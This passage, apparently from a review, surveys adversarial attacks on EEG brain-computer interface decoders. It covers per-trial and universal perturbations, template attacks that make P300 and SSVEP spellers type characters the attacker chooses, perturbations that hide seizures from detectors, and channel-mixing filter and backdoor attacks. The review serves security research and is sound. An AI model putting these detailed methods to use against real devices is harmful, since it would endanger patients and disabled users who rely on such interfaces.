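Zhang and Wu tested EEGNet, DeepConvNet and ShallowConvNet on the six-image P300, Kaggle error-related potential and four-class motor-imagery datasets. They allowed each sample to change by ε = 0.1 in the first two datasets and by 0.05 in the motor-imagery dataset, where they had found the networks more sensitive to noise. After preprocessing, the signals in all three datasets had a standard deviation close to 1.

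Their white-box attack, which they call unsupervised FGSM, replaces the true label with the network's own prediction. The perturbation then pushes each trial away from that prediction, whether or not it was correct.

They ran each test in two ways. In the first, they shuffled one person's trials, used 80% for training and validation, and attacked the other 20%. In the second, they trained on everyone except one person and attacked that person's trials. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over people.

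| Signal | Network | Same person, clean | Same person, attacked | New person, clean | New person, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 82 | 19 | 70 | 31 |
| P300 | DeepConvNet | 84 | 20 | 70 | 31 |
| P300 | ShallowConvNet | 82 | 19 | 67 | 33 |
| Error-related potential | EEGNet | 77 | 24 | 63 | 39 |
| Error-related potential | DeepConvNet | 72 | 35 | 67 | 33 |
| Error-related potential | ShallowConvNet | 71 | 32 | 68 | 32 |
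| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 67 | 16 | 45 | 24 |
| Motor imagery | DeepConvNet | 53 | 26 | 47 | 26 |
| Motor imagery | ShallowConvNet | 75 | 17 | 47 | 26 |

Random noise of the same amplitude hardly changed accuracy from its clean level, as expected from the linear argument. Under attack, EEGNet's balanced accuracy on the P300 set fell from 79% to 22%, almost as large a drop as in its plain accuracy.

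Most of the attacked networks did worse than guessing. With two classes, reversing every output also corrects the decoder's mistakes, so accuracy falls to 100% minus the clean accuracy. For EEGNet on P300 data, that would be 18% for the same person and 30% for a new person. Zhang and Wu measured 19% and 31%, so the attack seems to have reversed almost every output in both tests, even though accuracy fell by 62 points for the same person and only 39 for a new person. The share of outputs that changed would therefore have been a better measure of robustness than the drop in accuracy.

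Some spellers use error-related potentials to delete mistakes. If their detector were right only 24% of the time, as in this result, they would delete many correct letters and keep many wrong ones.

Zhang and Wu also tested whether transforming the signal first would protect a decoder. They used common spatial patterns to reduce the 22 motor-imagery channels to eight, then converted these to spectrograms, which show power at each time and frequency. A different network classified the spectrograms. Every step was differentiable, so they could compute a perturbation of the original recording. These perturbations reduced accuracy from 74% to 20%, while random noise reduced it to 72%.

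Chowdhury and Hossain also used spectrograms, but perturbed the images themselves. This assumes that the attacker has access to a later stage of processing, and an altered image need not correspond to any possible recording. Their results are hard to interpret. DeepConvNet had an accuracy of 48% on clean data, 6% after an attack of unstated size, and 99% after an attack with ε = 0.1. Chowdhury and Hossain attribute the high accuracies partly to averaging the outputs of several networks, but averaging doesn't explain why an attack should double a network's accuracy.

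### Classical decoders and separate sessions

In the 2019 tests on a single person, shuffling put trials from the same session into both the training and the test data. This probably made the decoders look better than they would on another day. Bindra instead trained on each person's first motor-imagery session and attacked trials from the second, using PGD with 40 steps and two restarts.

The test also included two classical decoders, CSP+LDA and a filter-bank version, FBCSP+LDA. FBCSP+LDA splits the signal into eight frequency bands, computes spatial filters for each band and passes 128 features to the linear classifier. Clean accuracy was 59% for EEGNet, 59% for CSP+LDA and 62% for FBCSP+LDA, compared with 25% for guessing. The next table shows how many percentage points each decoder lost.

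| ε | EEGNet | CSP+LDA | FBCSP+LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 26 | 33 | 24 |
| 0.50 | 42 | 52 | 43 |
| 1.00 | 56 | 58 | 59 |

At ε = 0.25, the 95% confidence interval was 22 to 30 points for EEGNet and 30 to 37 for CSP+LDA, so CSP+LDA was probably more fragile. The interval for FBCSP+LDA, 21 to 27 points, largely overlaps EEGNet's. At ε = 1, all three decoders were almost always wrong. The classical decoders were no safer than EEGNet against an attacker who knows the decoder, as expected from the linear argument.

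### Why the same ε had a smaller effect

At ε = 0.05, Zhang and Wu's one-step attack lowered EEGNet's accuracy on motor imagery by 51 points, while Bindra's 40-step attack lowered it by only six. Both experiments used similar networks and recordings from the same people. The smaller drop is evidence that the newer decoder was safer only if the norm, scaling and data split were comparable.

The most likely explanation is a difference in norms. Zhang and Wu's ε limits each sample separately. Bindra does not state the norm, but it may be L2, as in the audit's certificates. If so, a budget of 0.25 spread evenly over 22,000 samples would be about 0.0017 per sample, roughly thirty times smaller than the 2019 perturbation. The signal-to-perturbation ratio would be about 55 dB instead of 25.5 dB.

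A third experiment on the same data supports this reading. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) trained EEGNet on one session and tested it on the other, as Bindra did, but stated a limit per sample, as Zhang and Wu did. Rehman and Shafique also standardised each channel with a running average, much as the 2019 study did. With ε = 0.005, a tenth of the 2019 limit, PGD reduced accuracy from 57% to 23%.

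Rehman and Shafique's trials had 22 channels and 4.5 seconds at 250 samples a second, or 24,750 numbers. Changing each number by 0.005 gives an L2 norm of about 0.79. If Bindra's budgets are L2 norms, this falls between the budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, at which EEGNet lost 42 and 56 points. Rehman and Shafique measured a loss of 35 points, which should be somewhat smaller than Bindra's because their attacker also had to respect the limit per sample. If Bindra's budgets were instead limits per sample, a perturbation ten times as large as Rehman and Shafique's would have caused about a sixth of the loss. Only a very different scaling or a badly tuned attack could account for that.

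Scaling seems unlikely to explain the gap, because Bindra standardised each trial and the other two groups standardised with a running average, so all three signals should have a variance near 1. The data split can't explain it either, since Rehman and Shafique also used separate sessions and found EEGNet very fragile. Separate sessions do lower clean accuracy, but only by about eight points here, so they leave only slightly less accuracy for an attack to remove.

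The number of PGD steps made little difference in Rehman and Shafique's tests. In a pilot with ε = 0.005, PGD gave the same average accuracy with 10, 20 and 50 steps. Over the full test set, PGD beat single-step FGSM by only 0.06 points at ε = 0.001 and 0.93 points at 0.01. These results are consistent with EEGNet being almost linear over such short distances.

The newer experiments therefore suggest that EEGNet is more fragile than the 2019 results indicated. A budget of 0.005 corresponds to about 46 dB. On a channel with a standard deviation of 10 µV, it is a change of 0.05 µV, which is probably below the noise of many amplifiers. Zhang and Wu also found that accuracy fell quickly as ε increased and then levelled off, so their main budget may have been larger than necessary.

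Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by stating the norm and the scaling together. *SAFE* (2026), a study of decoders trained without pooling people's data, does part of this by defining ε as a multiple of the signal's standard deviation. It uses values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 for its white-box attacks, which include AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that doesn't depend on the tester's choice of step size.

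### Decoders compressed for small devices

A portable BCI may have to run its decoder on a small processor. Engineers shrink networks by pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, or by quantisation, which stores numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. Both change the network's gradients, so they might make attacks harder.

Rehman and Shafique found almost no such benefit. They trained each network from three random starting points for each of nine people and compressed it in several ways. With half its weights removed, EEGNet had an accuracy of 58% on clean trials and 24% under PGD at ε = 0.005. The 8-bit versions had 57% and 23%, the same as the uncompressed network. With 70% of its weights removed, the network still had 24% under attack, but its accuracy on clean trials was only 26%, about what guessing would give, so the attack could hardly lower it.

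Quantised networks can appear more robust than they are because rounding gives a function with flat steps, so its gradient is often zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Rehman and Shafique avoided this by attacking simulated 8-bit networks that had usable gradients. As a check, they computed perturbations on the 32-bit network and applied them to the 8-bit one, which left 22.8% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for a direct attack. They also ran 8-bit networks on a small NVIDIA computer, where 95–98% of the outputs matched the simulation on both clean and attacked trials.

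Pruning slightly reduced transfer. Rehman and Shafique measured transfer by dividing the accuracy lost to a perturbation from another version of the network by the accuracy lost to a direct attack, so a ratio of 1 means that the borrowed perturbation works equally well. Between the full and half-pruned EEGNet, the ratio was 0.96 in one direction and 0.93 in the other, compared with more than 0.99 for quantisation. The gradients of the half-pruned network also pointed in slightly different directions from those of the full network. Reducing transfer by a few percent is not enough for a defence.

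The choice of network affected accuracy under attack more than compression did. ShallowConvNet and EEGNet both scored about 57% on clean trials, but at the same budget ShallowConvNet scored 42% and EEGNet 23%. In the 2019 tests, with a budget ten times as large, the attacked networks scored 17% and 16%, so testing only at one large budget can hide a real difference between decoders.

### Sensor noise and lost channels

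Decoders also have to cope with disturbances that are not deliberate, such as loose electrodes and electrical noise. Bindra applied several of these to EEGNet and compared the drops in performance with the 26-point drop caused by PGD at ε = 0.25. At severity 0.5, performance fell by 31 points with Gaussian noise, 32 with noise in the high-beta band and 29 with channel dropout. At severity 0.1, it fell by only three points with Gaussian noise but by 16 with channel dropout. Shifting the signal by 32 samples reduced performance by less than two points.

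PGD probably needed a much smaller perturbation than ordinary noise to cause a similar loss of accuracy. Bindra doesn't define the severity units, but they are probably standard deviations of the scaled signal for noise and the share of channels removed for dropout. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 over 22,000 samples has an L2 norm of about 74, roughly 300 times the PGD budget if that budget was an L2 norm. Strong noise reduced accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing, while strong PGD reduced EEGNet's accuracy to about 3% because it pushed each trial away from the right answer.

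Channel loss is the more worrying of the ordinary disturbances. If severity 0.1 means a tenth of the channels, EEGNet lost more than a quarter of its accuracy when about two of 22 electrodes dropped out. But all these tests changed the signal after filtering and standardisation. Halving the signal's amplitude at that stage lowered accuracy by 30 points. In a real device, the standardisation step would correct a constant change in amplitude before the signal reached the decoder. Bindra acknowledges this limitation.

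*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) presents a test program for epileptic seizure detectors that adds such disturbances at a more realistic point, before the detector preprocesses the signal. It applies electrode noise, mains hum, lost channels and similar faults to the signal in microvolts. FGSM and PGD then perturb the preprocessed windows. The attacker can push the detector towards reporting a seizure, towards reporting none, or towards the opposite of its current output.

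One attack hides seizures and the other gives staff many false alarms. These errors harm patients in different ways, and a single accuracy figure would combine them, so Mohammadi and Zarei count missed seizures and false alarms per 24 hours. They also measure how early or late the detector marks each seizure.

With their settings, PGD takes ten steps of 0.01, so it can't move a sample more than 0.1 from its starting value, but the listed budgets go up to 1.0. Unless the user increases the step size or the number of steps, PGD will use only a fraction of the larger budgets and may be weaker than FGSM.

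### Decoders that output a number

Some decoders estimate a quantity, such as how drowsy a driver is. There is no class boundary to cross, so the attacker has to choose how far to move the estimate. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, looked for the smallest perturbation that raises the output g by a chosen amount t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + t.

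They solved this in two ways. The first method minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for falling short of t, and searches for the best weighting of the two terms. The second takes small gradient-sign steps, as PGD does. In both, the penalty becomes zero once the output has moved far enough.

For a decoder that is linear in the samples, with weight vector w, the smallest perturbation that shifts the estimate by t has an L2 norm of t/‖w‖₂. This norm is the same for every trial, whereas a classifier is hard to attack on trials far from its boundary.

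Meng and colleagues attacked decoders that estimated drowsiness in 15 people during a driving simulation and reaction time in 17 people during an attention test. The decoders, ridge regression (a linear method) and a small neural network, used the power in the theta and alpha bands (4–7 and 7–13 Hz) on each channel. With t = 0.2, both attacks succeeded on at least about 99% of trials. Random noise of about the same L2 size as the larger perturbations never succeeded.

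When the training and test data came from the same people, the first attack raised the neural network's average drowsiness estimate from 0.37 to 0.57. That shift of 0.2 is larger than the network's typical error on clean data, 0.14, and about as large as the clean errors across all decoders, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. A monitoring program might not flag any single altered estimate, but the shifts all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel over many trials the way ordinary errors partly do.

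Meng and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a drowsy driver appear alert. Their experiments only raised the estimates, which would cause false alarms in drowsiness detection. The same method can lower the estimates if an attacker changes the sign of the target, but Meng and colleagues didn't report results for that direction.

### Changing only a few channels or samples

Most of these attacks change every sample on every channel. An attacker who can reach only one electrode, or interfere only briefly, needs a sparse perturbation. *SAGA*, by Feng, Wang and Ding, presents an attack for this case that uses PGD but learns a mask to select which channels and time points to change. Chowdhury and Hossain report that it lowered accuracy by an average of 77.02% while changing 5% of the data, but they don't say whether this means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy.

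If the linear decoder's weights follow a bell curve, an attacker confined to a random 5% of the samples needs a perturbation with an L2 norm √20 ≈ 4.5 times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. Choosing the 5% with the largest weights reduces that factor to about 1.9. Each chosen sample then has to move about 3.6 times as far as it would in the unrestricted attack, so a sparse attack may be easier to see on a plot even though it leaves most of the recording untouched.

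In practice, an attacker may not be able to choose which channels to change. A device near one electrode can change only the channels it reaches, and these may not have the largest weights. Later work has added other constraints. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) lists sparse attacks on maps of brain activity, attacks with physical constraints, and attacks that filter the signal instead of adding to it. *Time-Frequency Jointed Imperceptible Adversarial Attack to Brainprint Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2024) extends the attacks to decoders that identify a person from EEG, and criticises earlier methods for ignoring the signal's frequency content.

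### Implants, fMRI, muscle signals and speech

All the experiments above used EEG, and their numbers shouldn't be applied to other types of recording without new tests. The attacker's advantage over noise depends partly on the number of inputs and the correlations between them, which differ between EEG, fMRI, muscle signals and implanted electrodes.

Some work on other recordings is less relevant to this question than it sounds. Bok and colleagues' fMRI experiments, for example, did not perturb the brain recording. *Cyberattacks on Miniature Brain Implants to Disrupt Spontaneous Neural Signaling* (2020) defines two attacks, neuronal flooding and neuronal scanning, that use an implant to disturb the neurons themselves. These attacks could harm a patient even if the implant had no decoder, and they do not show how easily a decoder's output changes.

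When a language model turns a speech decoder's output into sentences, it might repair an isolated error because the wrong word doesn't fit. It might also turn a few well-chosen errors into a fluent sentence that the user never intended. Error rates for single sounds wouldn't measure either effect, so a test would have to attack the decoder and the language model together and compare whole sentences with what the user was trying to say.

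### Timing and the missing user

A perturbation computed for a single trial is ready only after that trial ends. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) identifies this as a limitation of Zhang and Wu's method.

How serious this problem is depends on the attacker's position. Malicious software that receives each complete trial just before the decoder does could alter it and pass it on with little delay. A device on the wireless link would have to hold back the signal for about the length of a trial, which a timing check could detect. An attacker who adds voltages at the electrodes can't change earlier samples. Even a perturbation computed in advance has to arrive at the right moment. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) treats this as a separate requirement, since some attacks work best only if the attacker knows exactly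 when the trial starts.

Stored recordings also don't show how a user would react to an attack. Each trial in the Kaggle set contains a person's response to feedback from the original speller. An attack can make the error detector misclassify that response, but the next trial in the file stays the same. A real user might concentrate harder, try to correct the letter or stop using the device, and any of these would change the signal that the decoder and the attacker receive next.

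## Experiments with a perturbation fixed in advance

An EEG signal reaches the decoder sample by sample, so an attacker working in real time has to start adding the perturbation before the trial is complete. A procedure is causal if its output at any moment depends only on the input received by then. FGSM and PGD aren't causal because they need the complete trial. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to attacking a voice command, which the phone has already received by the time the attacker has recorded it and computed a perturbation.

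In the simplest causal attack, the attacker computes a perturbation beforehand from old recordings and adds it to new trials regardless of what they contain. A causal attacker could also adapt, for example by watching the first few flashes of a P300 speller and adjusting the perturbation for the rest. The attacks below don't adapt, so in this respect they may understate what a real-time attacker could do.

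### One perturbation for every trial

Adding a fixed perturbation v to the input of a linear decoder with weights w shifts the score of every trial by the same amount, w·v, so it pushes all trials towards the same class. A large enough v only makes the decoder give the same output every time, whereas perturbations computed separately for each trial can reverse almost every output.

A universal perturbation is a fixed v that causes errors on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues discovered such perturbations for image networks. Their algorithm goes through the training images one at a time. If adding the current v to an image doesn't change the network's output, the algorithm adds to v the smallest further change that would, then shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit.

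In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Liu, Meng and colleagues adapted this algorithm to EEG and compared it with a method of their own, total loss minimization. Their method keeps the decoder fixed and trains v as if it were a set of network parameters, by gradient descent on batches of trials. It solves

minimise over v: E[ℓ(x + v, y)] + α · C(x, v), with ‖v‖ ≤ ε,

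where E is the average over the training trials. For an untargeted attack, ℓ is log p_y(x + v), the logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to class y. Minimising it makes the decoder less confident in y. Liu and colleagues used the decoder's own prediction as y, since a real attacker wouldn't know the true label. For a targeted attack on class t, ℓ is −log p_t(x + v), and minimising it makes the decoder more confident in t. The optional penalty C, with weight α, can be the L1 norm of v, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer samples, or the L2 norm, which reduces its overall size. After each step, the method clips v so that no sample exceeds the budget.

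These experiments used the same datasets and network designs as Zhang and Wu, with ε = 0.2 per sample. This is twice Zhang and Wu's limit for the P300 and error-related potential datasets and four times the limit for motor imagery. The table gives accuracy in percent for decoders trained and tested on the same person.

| Signal | Network | Clean | Random noise | Image algorithm | Total loss minimization |
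|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 81 | 80 | 18 | 17 |
| P300 | DeepConvNet | 82 | 82 | 20 | 19 |
| P300 | ShallowConvNet | 80 | 80 | 46 | 20 |
| Error-related potential | EEGNet | 76 | 69 | 32 | 30 |
| Error-related potential | DeepConvNet | 69 | 69 | 44 | 40 |
| Error-related potential | ShallowConvNet | 70 | 69 | 52 | 40 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 61 | 47 | 29 | 25 |
| Motor imagery | DeepConvNet | 50 | 47 | 35 | 26 |
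| Motor imagery | ShallowConvNet | 74 | 68 | 29 | 25 |

Total loss minimization did at least as well as the image algorithm in every case, and much better against ShallowConvNet on the P300 set. Random noise with the same maximum amplitude usually did little harm. But for EEGNet on motor imagery, noise alone caused a 14-point drop, so the careful choice of v explains only part of the fall to 25%.

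EEGNet's 17% accuracy on the P300 set is close to the 19% that Zhang and Wu obtained with a separate perturbation for each trial, but the decoder failed in a different way. The fixed perturbation made its outputs constant, as the linear argument predicts. One flash in six shows the chosen image, so a decoder that reports a P300 after every flash is right about 17% of the time and has a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is what Liu and colleagues measured. Zhang and Wu's attack had lowered balanced accuracy to 22% because it reversed the outputs.

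A decoder that always gives the same answer is useless to the user, but the fault is easy to detect. Counting the outputs would reveal a speller that reports a P300 after every flash. The fault is harder to detect in a seizure detector, where "no seizure" is the normal answer nearly all the time. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, Aminifar computed universal perturbations, too small to see, that made a seizure detector miss most seizures.

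Targeted perturbations give the attacker more control because they push the decoder toward an output the attacker chooses. Liu and colleagues tested them on decoders trained without any data from the person under attack. EEGNet gave the chosen output on 96% of P300 trials, at least 98% of motor-imagery trials and more than 99% of error-related potential trials. The lowest rate was 83%, for ShallowConvNet on the P300 set. The attacker needed access to the decoder but no recordings of the victim, because a fairly small number of other people's trials was enough to compute the perturbations.

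Without a penalty on perturbation size, the signal-to-perturbation ratio on the P300 set was between 14 and 15 dB, close to the 14 dB of a perturbation that uses the full budget of 0.2 on every sample. An L2 penalty raised the ratio to 20–21 dB, while average accuracy under attack rose only from 17.2% to 17.9%, so an attacker could use the penalty and lose little effectiveness. Liu and colleagues say that their perturbations were mostly smaller than those of the image algorithm, which had ratios of 17 to 18 dB on this set. However, the ratios they give for their own perturbations in this comparison are identical to those from the runs with an L2 penalty, although they list no penalty among the settings for the main experiments. Without the penalty, their P300 perturbations were larger than those of the image algorithm.

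Liu and colleagues also tried adding the same waveform to every channel, which would be easier to do in practice. This lowered EEGNet's accuracy on P300 data to 47% instead of 17%, and it left ShallowConvNet's accuracy on motor imagery at 74%, the same as without an attack. The attack probably had no effect on motor imagery because decoders for that task compare electrodes over different parts of the head, which cancels out a waveform common to all of them.

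### How the speller types Z instead of 7

A fixed perturbation becomes more useful to an attacker who can choose when to add it. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a 36-character P300 speller with a Riemannian decoder. They needed only one perturbation, or template, for each user. Adding the template makes the decoder classify a flash that produced no P300 as one that did.

They built the template from the training recordings. For each person, 85 characters with fifteen repeats and ten non-target flashes per repeat give 12,750 trials without a P300. For each of these trials, they computed the direction that most quickly moves the decoder towards the answer "target". They scaled every direction to the same length, so that no single trial dominated, and added them up:

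P = −Σ ∇ₓL(x, target) / ‖∇ₓL(x, target)‖.

The minus sign is there because the attacker wants to reduce the loss for "target". Adding up directions makes sense if the decision boundary is flat, but Zhang and colleagues found that it also worked surprisingly well on a Riemannian decoder, whose boundary is curved. They then filtered P to 0.1–15 Hz, kept the first 350 milliseconds and scaled each channel to an L2 norm of 0.5.

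In one example, the user wants to type 7, in the last row and third column, and the attacker wants the speller to type Z, in the fifth row and second column. Of the row and column containing Z, one flashes at 0 milliseconds and the other at 700. The attacker adds the template from 0 to 350 milliseconds and again from 700 to 1,050, and leaves the rest of the signal unchanged. The brain's response to the 7 is still in the recording, but the decoder now gives higher scores to the fifth row and second column, so the speller types Z.

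A 350-millisecond template lasts for two flashes, so its second half overlaps with the flash of another row or column. The template is not aligned with the start of that second flash, and Zhang and colleagues found that a misaligned template acts like random noise.

The attacker has to know which row or column is flashing at each moment, but not that the user wants to type a 7. Because the order is random, the attacker would have to read the speller's timing signals or watch its screen. In the offline experiment, the attacker already has this information.

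Zhang and colleagues tested each of the 36 characters as the attacker's target on 100 recorded characters per person. For subject A with fifteen repeats, the attack reduced the share of characters that came out as the user intended from 91% to 4%, and produced the attacker's character 95% of the time. With Gaussian noise of the same energy, 92% came out as intended. The attacker's target matched the user's intended character in one case out of 36, or 2.8%, which accounts for most of the 4% that still came out as intended under attack.

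Two people are a small sample, but Zhang and colleagues report that the attack also succeeded on recordings from eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis.

### Why repetition helped the attacker

Spellers repeat each flash because background activity differs between repeats, while the P300 appears every time. The template also appears every time, so repetition doesn't filter it out. The next table gives the percentage of characters that matched the user's or the attacker's choice.

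| Subject | Repeats | User, no attack | User, under attack | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 64 | 7 | 83 |
| A | 10 | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A | 15 | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| B | 5 | 79 | 11 | 71 |
| B | 10 | 91 | 6 | 86 |
| B | 15 | 93 | 5 | 91 |

With five repeats, the attacker controlled subject A's speller more reliably than subject A did without an attack.

A simple model explains the pattern. In it, the speller adds up a score for each row over K repeats. With each flash, the template adds m on average to the score of the attacker's row, the user's P300 adds p to that of the user's row, and background activity makes the score vary with standard deviation s. After K repeats, the attacker's row leads by K(m − p) on average, with a standard deviation of s√(2K). The ratio of the average lead to its standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to √K.

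More repeats help the attacker if m is larger than p, and the user if m is smaller, because repetition removes chance variation and the stronger signal then determines the outcome. In this experiment the template was stronger. The same repeats could protect a user against an attacker limited to a smaller template, so it would be useful to know the template size above which repeats help the attacker.

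Averaging the trials before decoding them has a similar effect. If the background is independent across trials, averaging fifteen of them reduces its power by about 12 dB and leaves the template unchanged. A template 21 dB below the signal in a single trial would be about 9 dB below the remaining background.

This should also help a defender who looks for the template. Zhang and colleagues averaged 3,000 trials with a P300 and 15,000 without one, before and after the attack, and saw hardly any difference. But averaging probably hid most of the template. If the user wants Y and the attacker wants N, only two of the ten non-target flashes in each round carry the template from the start, so averaging over all ten shrinks it to a fifth of its size. Averaging each row and column separately would keep it at full size and be a fairer test of whether it is visible.

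### Steering an SSVEP speller

The SSVEP speller is harder to attack because it has no fixed weights. Canonical correlation analysis finds a new weighted sum of channels for every trial and every candidate frequency. The speller also has 40 possible outputs instead of two.

Zhang and colleagues computed a separate template δ for each of the 40 characters. Ideally, δ would maximise the correlation between the perturbed trial and the reference waves for the attacker's frequency. This correlation is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of a matrix S, which depends on the trial and the reference waves, and it is awkward to differentiate because S isn't symmetric. Zhang and colleagues used the fact that the largest eigenvalue can't be smaller than the average one. They maximised the sum of the eigenvalues instead, which is just the sum of the diagonal entries of S:

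maximise over δ: Σ tr S(x + δ, Y) − α‖δ‖,

where Y holds the reference waves, the first sum runs over the training trials and α sets the penalty for a large perturbation. They restricted δ to 7–90 Hz, so that the speller's own filter would let it through, and stopped when the signal-to-perturbation ratio had fallen to about 25 dB. For each person, they used 40 trials to compute the templates and another 200 to test them.

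Averaged over all eight people, the user's accuracy fell from 87% to 22%, and the attacker's character came out about 80% of the time. In six of the eight, the attacker could force any character with a success rate of 70–100%. The attack worked less well on the other two. In subject 3, the attacker succeeded 58% of the time and the user's accuracy fell from 88% to 44%. In subject 25, the attacker succeeded only 17% of the time and the user still got 78% of characters right.

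Zhang and colleagues attribute this to individual differences. In tests with simpler noise, they added a sine wave at one of the 40 flicker frequencies, chosen at random, also at 25 dB. Subject 25's speller was least affected, with 84% accuracy. The three people for whom the attacker succeeded every time were the three most affected, with accuracies between 48% and 59%. Perhaps subject 25's brain responds more strongly to the flicker, so that a perturbation of the same relative size can't outweigh it.

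The eight people were the best performers out of 35. Spellers used by people with weaker responses would probably be easier to steer, since the attacker would have a weaker signal to outweigh. But those spellers also make more mistakes without an attack, so the attack would reduce their accuracy less.

### Timing

Zhang and colleagues also tested adding the templates late. For the P300 speller, the attacker's success fell quickly and the user's accuracy recovered as the delay grew. The SSVEP speller was much less sensitive to delay.

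The difference comes from how the two decoders handle timing. The P300 decoder expects a response at a particular time after the flash. If a template has a component at 5 Hz, a delay of 100 milliseconds inverts that component, so it pushes the decoder away from the answer the attacker wants. The SSVEP decoder compares the signal with both a sine and a cosine at each frequency, and a weighted sum of the two can match a wave with any starting point. Delaying a periodic template therefore hardly changes its correlation with the reference waves.

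A full-length universal perturbation for P300 data should also be sensitive to timing. The one that Liu and colleagues computed for EEGNet had most of its energy between 3 and 8 Hz, and a delay of about 60 to 170 milliseconds, depending on the frequency, inverts a wave in that range.

They tried to avoid this problem with smaller templates that covered only some channels and a short stretch of time. During training, they placed each template at random positions within the trials, so that it had to work anywhere, and then tested it at 30 random positions in each trial. These small templates were generally effective, though less so with fewer channels or a shorter duration.

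For the P300 set, however, the small templates only pushed the decoder towards "no P300". The speller attack requires faking a P300, and faking one at an arbitrary moment may be harder than hiding one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an attacker could spell words without knowing when the flashes occur.

This limits a claim by Bagley and colleagues that an attacker can compute a universal perturbation once and then inject it continuously, without observing any trial. Continuous injection works for periodic perturbations and perhaps for small templates trained at random positions. A full-length perturbation that is not timed to the start of each trial would usually be misaligned with the trial.

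### Square waves and filters

An attacker may not need to compute a template for SSVEP spellers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* describes an attack by Bian and colleagues that adds a square wave at the flicker frequency of the character the attacker wants. The attack made two decoders based on canonical correlation analysis output that character almost every time. Trial length made little difference, the wave could start at any point in its cycle, and preprocessing didn't remove it.

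A square wave of frequency f and amplitude A is a sum of sine waves:

(4A/π) · [sin(2πft) + ⅓ sin(6πft) + ⅕ sin(10πft) + …].

A square wave at frequency f contains the frequencies f, 3f, 5f and so on, and the first three hold about 93% of its power. The speller that Zhang and colleagues attacked has reference waves at f, 2f, 3f, 4f and 5f, so nearly all of the square wave's power is at frequencies that such a decoder uses to detect a response. A filter can't easily remove the square wave, because it has to let through the same frequencies from the user's brain. These decoders also need no training, so an attacker doesn't have to steal a trained model and only has to know which character flickers at which frequency.

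A perturbation this simple may have to be larger to work. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a single sine wave at 25 dB lowered the average accuracy from 87% to about 68%, a much smaller drop than their computed templates caused. A square wave that succeeds almost every time probably has to be stronger than that sine wave.

Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, replaced the added waveform with a filter that mixes the channels. If x(t) is the list of readings from all C channels at one moment, the attacker passes on

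x′(t) = W x(t),

where W is a fixed matrix with C rows and C columns. They computed W so that the decoder would misclassify the filtered trials, and accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. They also describe a backdoor version, in which the filter serves as the hidden trigger.

The filter is causal because it needs only the current readings. It also works the same way at every moment, so the attacker doesn't have to know when a trial starts. For 22 channels, W has 484 entries, while a universal perturbation for Liu and colleagues' motor-imagery trials has 5,632 (22 × 256).

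Unlike a fixed waveform, a filter can also push a linear decoder's output in different directions on different trials, because the change it makes, (W − I)x(t), where I is the identity matrix, depends on the signal. For example, a matrix that swaps every electrode on the left side of the head with its counterpart on the right would make imagined left-hand movements look much like right-hand ones, and vice versa. The signal-to-perturbation ratio would be very low, but each trace would still be genuine EEG, and a clinician might see nothing unusual. A limit on ‖δ‖ is therefore a poor guide to how noticeable a filter is.

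The attacks ask for different things from the attacker. The table combines the review's assessment with the timing results above.

| Attack | Control over the channels | Start of trial or flash |
|---|---|---|
| P300 template | A different waveform on each | Must be known |
| SSVEP template | A different waveform on each | Matters little |
| Full-length universal perturbation | A different waveform on each for full effect | Should be known for full effect |
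| Small template | A few channels | Need not be known |
| Square wave | The same waveform on all | Need not be known |
| Filter | Reads and replaces all | Need not be known |

### Comparison with images

An image attacker usually has the whole image before computing a perturbation, so a universal perturbation mainly saves effort. For EEG, it lets the attacker act before the whole trial has been recorded. Universal perturbations for images also usually aim only to cause some error in a neural network, whereas Zhang and colleagues made decoders that weren't neural networks output characters chosen by the attacker.

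The small EEG templates resemble adversarial patches, which are small pictures that mislead an image classifier wherever they are placed in a larger picture. Moving a template along the trial changes its timing, much as moving a patch changes its position. Image classifiers have to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, but P300 decoders are designed to detect a response at a fixed delay after a flash. The patch idea should therefore carry over better to SSVEP and motor imagery than to the P300.

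Later work has mostly looked for other ways to compute the perturbation. *Generative Perturbation Network for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Computer Interfaces* presents a neural network that generates universal perturbations, with the same design for targeted and untargeted attacks. *SW-ProxyCE* mentions a 2025 method by Zhong and colleagues that uses an attention mechanism to guide the universal perturbation. However v is computed, the attacker must still add it at the right moment when the decoder is time-locked to a flash.

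## Experiments in which the attacker cannot see the decoder

Nearly all the attacks described so far used the gradients of the target decoder. A manufacturer can keep those gradients secret, but an attacker can compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target.

### Why a borrowed perturbation can work

Let w be the weights of a linear target decoder and u those of the attacker's substitute. The best perturbation against the substitute moves every sample by ε in the direction of the sign of uᵢ. It shifts the target's score by

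ε(w₁ sign(u₁) + … + wₙ sign(uₙ)).

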